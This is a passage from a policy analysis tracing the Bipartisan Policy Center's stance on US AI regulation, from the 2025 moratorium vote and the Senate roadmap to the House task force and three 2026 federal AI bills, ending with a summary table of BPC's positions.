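Congress, meanwhile, was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans had included in their budget bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium, arguing that companies needed consistent national rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). Opponents included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general, who wanted states to remain free to protect their residents.

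On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of the federal effort. The margin is weaker evidence of what senators wanted instead, because they voted only on removing the moratorium. Senators who wanted a shorter pause, a national AI law or no federal interference could all vote to strike it.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium from ordinary preemption because a moratorium suspends the states' authority only temporarily and need not replace state law with federal law. BPC treats a moratorium as a kind of preemption but makes the same distinction by calling it "preemption without replacement".

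In the hiring software example, a moratorium might have stopped New York City from enforcing its audit rule and Colorado from enforcing its AI law against the vendor. Federal discrimination law would still have applied to the employer, but no federal AI statute would have required the audit.

In *Eight Considerations to Shape the Future of AI Governance*, published in late 2025, BPC drew a lesson from the vote. The paper's first consideration is that "preemption debates will hinge on federal standards", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*. BPC wrote that many senators had objected to the lack of a replacement as well as to the ten-year term. According to the wiki's summary, BPC also recommended pairing limited preemption with clear standards on privacy, impact assessments, transparency and enforcement, and said that any moratorium should define its scope,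 duration and exceptions.

BPC's position on preemption was partly a prediction that supporters were unlikely to get it without offering federal protections in return. That is different from claiming that states have a right to regulate AI. The political argument may well be the more important one for BPC, which looks for policies both parties can pass.

Andrew Fung of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, favoured the reverse order, with a pause on state regulation coming before federal standards. He thought ten years too long and objected to putting the measure in a budget bill, but he supported a three-year pause to give Congress time to develop a comprehensive federal framework. A deadline might push Congress to act, but Congress might also miss it, and companies that disliked regulation would have little reason to help it finish while the pause protected them. BPC's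 approach avoids the risk of having neither state regulation nor a federal framework, but it leaves the patchwork of state laws in place until Congress agrees on standards.

A federal standard need not displace every state law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and usually divides responsibility between the states and the federal government. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum and lets states adopt stronger protections. A similar minimum for the hiring software could require one bias audit nationwide and let New York City demand more. Companies that want identical rules everywhere would prefer a federal maximum, and a demand for "federal standards" could mean either a minimum or a maximum.

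The June 2026 House draft paired a three-year preemption with a duty on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Preemption was still in dispute that December, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it on a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

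### Whether BPC changed its position

BPC's clearest change came between 2021 and 2023, when it moved from asking agencies to review their own rules to asking Congress for AI governance laws. The change was gradual, since BPC had already questioned both sectoral rules and voluntary adoption in 2022. Throughout, it preferred to adjust rules to each use of AI.

The move from 2023 to 2025 looks more like a change of emphasis. In the NTIA letter, BPC had already complained about the patchwork and asked for clearer, more consistent laws nationwide, though it did not explicitly call on Congress to override the states. In 2023 it listed a handful of state and city measures. By late 2025, it counted thousands of AI bills introduced in state legislatures and hundreds enacted that year, and Congress had just voted on whether to suspend such laws. Limited preemption is a new, more specific remedy for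 the same complaint. Alongside it, BPC wanted standards on privacy, impact assessments and other matters, most of which it had been recommending for years.

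## BPC's responses to the Senate roadmap and the House report

BPC praised the Senate roadmap in May 2024, and that December BPC Action asked House leaders to continue their AI task force. In these responses, neither organisation asked for the AI governance laws that BPC had recommended to NTIA in June 2023. They mostly supported bipartisan work in general, along with better federal data, research and training.

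### BPC's statement on the roadmap

The Senate roadmap had eight sections with several recommendations in each, according to *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*, a law firm's summary by Stimers, Wooten and colleagues (2024). BPC responded in *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* under five headings of its own: government, health care, tax administration, the workforce and the Department of Energy. It agreed with almost everything it discussed and added requests.

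BPC agreed that the federal government should prepare its data for AI, a step it had already been advocating. It wanted a single "AI-ready data" infrastructure across government so that AI systems could access and use agencies' records. An agency whose records are scanned forms and mismatched databases will get little from AI, even with a very good model.

BPC said that the importance of funding NIST's work "cannot be overstated". It was "heartened" by the roadmap's language on funding but did not mention the proposed $32 billion a year. It added its own recommendation that Congress keep AI funding separate from general IT funding, so that cybersecurity would remain a distinct priority. If one budget covers both, an agency can put off replacing an insecure old system to buy a chatbot. BPC did not say which budget should pay for cleaning up data, which serves both purposes.

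The senators also wanted to recruit, retrain and keep federal workers who understand AI. BPC called the use of the US Digital Service and two fellowship programmes "a great start" and suggested three more measures. AmeriCorps, the national service programme, could take on AI literacy. Agencies with AI experts could lend them to agencies just setting up AI programmes. The government could also hire more people at its statistical agencies, whose staff already know how to handle large amounts of data.

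BPC's firmest request in the statement was for a federal data privacy law, which it said "must be established". This was the only economy-wide law it requested. BPC argued that AI would worsen existing privacy problems, and that companies and agencies would keep facing unanswered questions about liability until Congress addressed the technology underlying AI.

BPC came closest to discussing AI regulation when it addressed health care. It supported the roadmap's call for good data management and agreed that the Department of Health and Human Services needed the tools to develop a predictable regulatory framework for AI-enabled devices. It said that legislation must include guardrails to protect patients. BPC also pointed out that there were no specific guidelines for generative AI in health care and that lawmakers needed to look at administrative uses as well as medical ones.

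BPC applied the roadmap's general point about modernising government IT to taxes, on which it had recently published research. It wanted guidelines for AI that answers taxpayers' questions or screens for improper payments, with clear rules on data protection and training for the staff involved.

For workers outside government, BPC welcomed the senators' emphasis on training and recommended apprenticeships, internships, new kinds of credentials and lifelong learning. It also asked policymakers to consider whether social safety net programmes could cope with job losses caused by AI. It supported bipartisan immigration efforts to attract and retain people with AI skills but did not name a bill.

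BPC applauded the senators for looking at AI's rising demand for electricity, and it favoured better measurement of data centres' energy use and more openness about it. It came closest to criticising the roadmap over the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories had the world's two fastest supercomputers. BPC thought Congress was underusing the department and urged the senators to "think more strategically" about what it could contribute to a national AI strategy.

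### What BPC left out

BPC did not repeat its 2023 recommendation of one or more AI governance laws. It also did not discuss the roadmap's two main ideas about regulating AI systems, which were case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses and evaluation of the most capable models before release. BPC could easily have endorsed the first idea, which was close to its own position.

The 2024 statement treats transparency and explainability as topics for federal research. In 2023, BPC had treated the explainability of a system's results as one factor a regulator should examine when judging the system's risk. The 2024 statement does not mention bias or civil rights, which were central to the letter to NTIA.

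This has ordinary explanations. A press statement thanking four senators is a poor place to reopen an argument about statutes, and BPC's headings follow its own research programmes, which cover health, energy and the workforce. BPC returned to federal AI standards in late 2025, so it had not given up on them. But it did not say in the 2024 statement that it wanted Congress to write AI governance laws.

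### Consultation and its critics

BPC was "enthusiastic" that the senators had consulted so many people and organisations. It argued that wide consultation guards against "shortsighted or knee-jerk policies" that could harm Americans or hold back new technology. A law that Congress drafts quickly after a scandal may fit little beyond that case, and experts from several fields are more likely to notice that flaw before the law passes.

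Many advocacy groups saw the same process very differently. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected responses from experts and found that those from civil society were, with some exceptions, "almost uniformly negative". IBM's chief executive, by contrast, praised the roadmap. The objections were specific, but the collection is not a representative sample, since the editors asked some people directly and took other statements from groups' posts.

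The most common criticism of the roadmap was that the senators had produced no legislation. "The roadmap has no destination," said Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy in the group's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024). The group, which is concerned with catastrophic risks, had already published a model bill that would create a government office to collect information about dangerous AI capabilities. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill. His group also had a model bill, which would ban algorithmic discrimination and require bias tests before and after release.

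The senators had always meant to leave bills to the committees, some of which were working on them. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who called the roadmap "a first small step", pointed out that the Senate Rules Committee was already considering three bills on AI and elections. So the complaint is fairer as a criticism of the plan than as a claim that the Senate was doing nothing.

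The other main objection was to the closed meetings. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that a year of private discussions had stripped the result of corporate accountability and protections for basic rights. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute went further and called the forums "a stalling tactic", but offered no direct evidence of that motive.

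Some critics also said that the senators had heard good advice and ignored it, a criticism that is harder for BPC to answer. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that organisations had brought "mountains of evidence" of civil rights risks to the forums, but that the roadmap merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, in which a system harms one group more than another. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in an appendix. Consultation can prevent bad policy only if it affects what policymakers write, and the number of participants does not show whether it did.

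BPC had consulted people from three of these groups for its 2020 papers, so it knew their concerns, and it shared some of them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on the same Blueprint, said that the groups celebrating the roadmap were those "implacably opposed to any kind of AI governance". This was unfair to BPC, which had recommended AI governance laws the year before. But BPC's praise for the roadmap omitted that recommendation, which made it hard to distinguish from the praise of companies that wanted no such laws.

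BPC and some of the roadmap's critics agreed on privacy. Access Now, a digital rights group, praised the senators for recognising the need for a strong federal privacy law, though it found the roadmap too weak to prevent harm.

BPC worried that Congress would legislate too hastily, while the critics worried that it would not legislate at all. More than two years later, Congress has not passed the kind of broad AI law BPC described in 2023, so the critics' worry looks better founded.

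### BPC Action and the House task force

On 17 December 2024, the day the House task force published its report, BPC Action (2024) released a statement and a letter urging House leaders to continue the task force in the next Congress. BPC Action argued that the task force's work would encourage innovation, create jobs and keep the United States competitive while foreign rivals invested heavily in AI. It also called the task force an example of "smart and efficient policymaking" that would protect consumers and help businesses grow.

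BPC Action discussed none of the report's findings or recommendations in its statement, which it may well have written before reading the final report. BPC itself has no known assessment of the contents either, so there is no basis for saying that it supports the report's 89 recommendations or its principle of sectoral regulation.

In *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (January 2025), the Center for AI Policy called the House report's conclusions "non-committal and high-level" but argued that Congress should make the task force permanent so that members could finish their work.

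Other groups did take sides on the report's approach to regulation, in reactions that Iyer and Hendrix gathered. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation liked its reliance on sectoral regulators, which he thought made oversight "practical and precise". Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's safety online, objected that regulating by sector after harm occurs would miss serious harms that safer design could prevent. Under BPC's 2023 scheme, Congress would set broad protections first and agencies would then write the detailed rules, so BPC had some reason to agree with both.

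There is a similar problem with bills. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific proposals, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*. But Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) reported that the task force left specific bills out of the report because members disagreed about wording. Both accounts can be true if the members endorsed the proposals separately from the report. BPC Action's statement named none of the 14 proposals.

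Several members also wanted the task force to continue. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, hoped it would carry on or become a more formal select subcommittee, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Obernolte, the task force's chair, said its future was unclear. In May 2025, members of both parties were still encouraging Speaker Johnson to create a successor, Nextgov reported.

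House leaders did not continue the task force. On 9 December 2025, Jeffries said that Republicans had "abandoned" it and announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). Jeffries was blaming his political opponents, but the task force had ended, and by April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu were calling themselves its former heads. The new commission had only Democratic members, so it was no substitute for the bipartisan group BPC Action had wanted to keep.

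### The three 2026 bills

Obernolte kept working with Democrats and helped write three major AI proposals in 2026. Neither BPC nor BPC Action has a known position on any of them. The sponsors' announcements list no outside organisations as supporters, so BPC's absence means little. The comparisons below use BPC's published criteria, and BPC could judge the bills differently.

Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act on 27 April. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many based on the task force's recommendations, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The bill would promote voluntary standards and testing, widen access to shared research resources, update how federal agencies buy and manage AI, and pay for education and training. It would also increase penalties for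 AI-enabled fraud and support whistleblowers.

Much of this bill resembles BPC's 2024 statement, especially the parts on NIST, research and worker training. The main gap is binding rules for companies, which BPC wanted from Congress in 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, praised the bill's ideas but said that mandatory testing and evaluation should come next.

The Great American AI Act is a better test of BPC's views on preemption. Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, with support from four other members, and invited comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call reported that for three years the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy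 them.

New York City's audit rule for hiring tools would therefore probably survive, because it governs employers' use of the software, but a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would not. In less clear cases, such as a state law requiring vendors to test hiring software for bias before selling it, a court might have to decide whether the law regulates development or use.

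In return, the draft would place federal duties on the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

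This table compares the draft with BPC's late-2025 criteria for preemption, as Longterm Wiki summarises them.

| BPC's criterion | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|
| Defined scope, duration and exceptions | Met on paper: model development, three years, with use and deployment exempt |
| Transparency and enforcement | Largely met for the biggest developers |
| Impact assessments | Partly met: developers would assess catastrophic risks, which is much narrower than a review of all harms and benefits |
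| Privacy standards | Not among the aims in the sponsors' announcement |

The draft is thus much closer to BPC's criteria than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. It also relates to BPC's interest in jobs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, strongly opposed the preemption clause, telling Roll Call that it would turn the current minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. BPC's criteria are compatible with either a minimum or a maximum, so they do not settle that dispute.

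The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with the same four colleagues on 23 July, is narrower. It would require audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments from developers of the most advanced models, who would also have to publish model cards describing what a model can do and where it falls short. The bill would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In early September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026).

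BPC had complained about the same patchwork in 2023, and its *NTIA AI Accountability Comments* recommended continuous review and testing, which the bill would require. But BPC wanted the strictness of rules to depend mainly on how people use a system, while the bill's requirements depend on who built the model and how advanced it is. A small vendor of CV-scoring software would have no new duties under the bill, even though BPC listed access to jobs as a high-risk area.

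On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, BPC Action posted *Learning and Working in the Age of AI*, a one-page summary on AI and education produced with BPC. It recommends better data on education and jobs, AI literacy training in schools and workplaces, and a National Talent Council to coordinate federal agencies. It also proposes savings accounts that workers could take from job to job and spend on training, with contributions from employers, workers, government and philanthropy. These proposals develop what BPC had said about lifelong learning in 2024. None of them concerns the regulation of AI developers, and the summary does not mention any of the three bills.

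In August 2026 BPC Action listed only two other AI items on its website, the 2024 letter and a policy framework from September 2020. Its silence is slightly more informative than BPC's, because BPC Action has no comparable limit on lobbying. It might still have been undecided, busy with other issues, or sharing its views with the sponsors privately.

### BPC's position on each measure

| Measure | What BPC or BPC Action said | Position |
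|---|---|---|
| AI-ready data and NIST funding | Supported both; wanted AI money kept apart from general IT money | Endorsement |
| Federal AI workforce and worker training | Welcomed the roadmap's proposals and suggested more programmes | Endorsement |
| Federal privacy law | Said that one "must be established" | Endorsement |
| AI in health care | Agreed on data and devices; pointed to gaps on generative AI and administrative uses | Partial agreement |
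| Department of Energy | Applauded the work on energy demand; wanted a larger role for the department | Partial agreement |
| Roadmap's ideas on high-risk uses and capable models | Nothing in its statement | Silence |
| Continuing the House task force | BPC Action urged House leaders to do so | Endorsement |
| House report's recommendations | No known assessment | Silence |
| American Leadership in AI Act | No known position | Silence |
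| Great American AI Act draft | No known position | Silence |
| FRONTIER Act | No known position | Silence |
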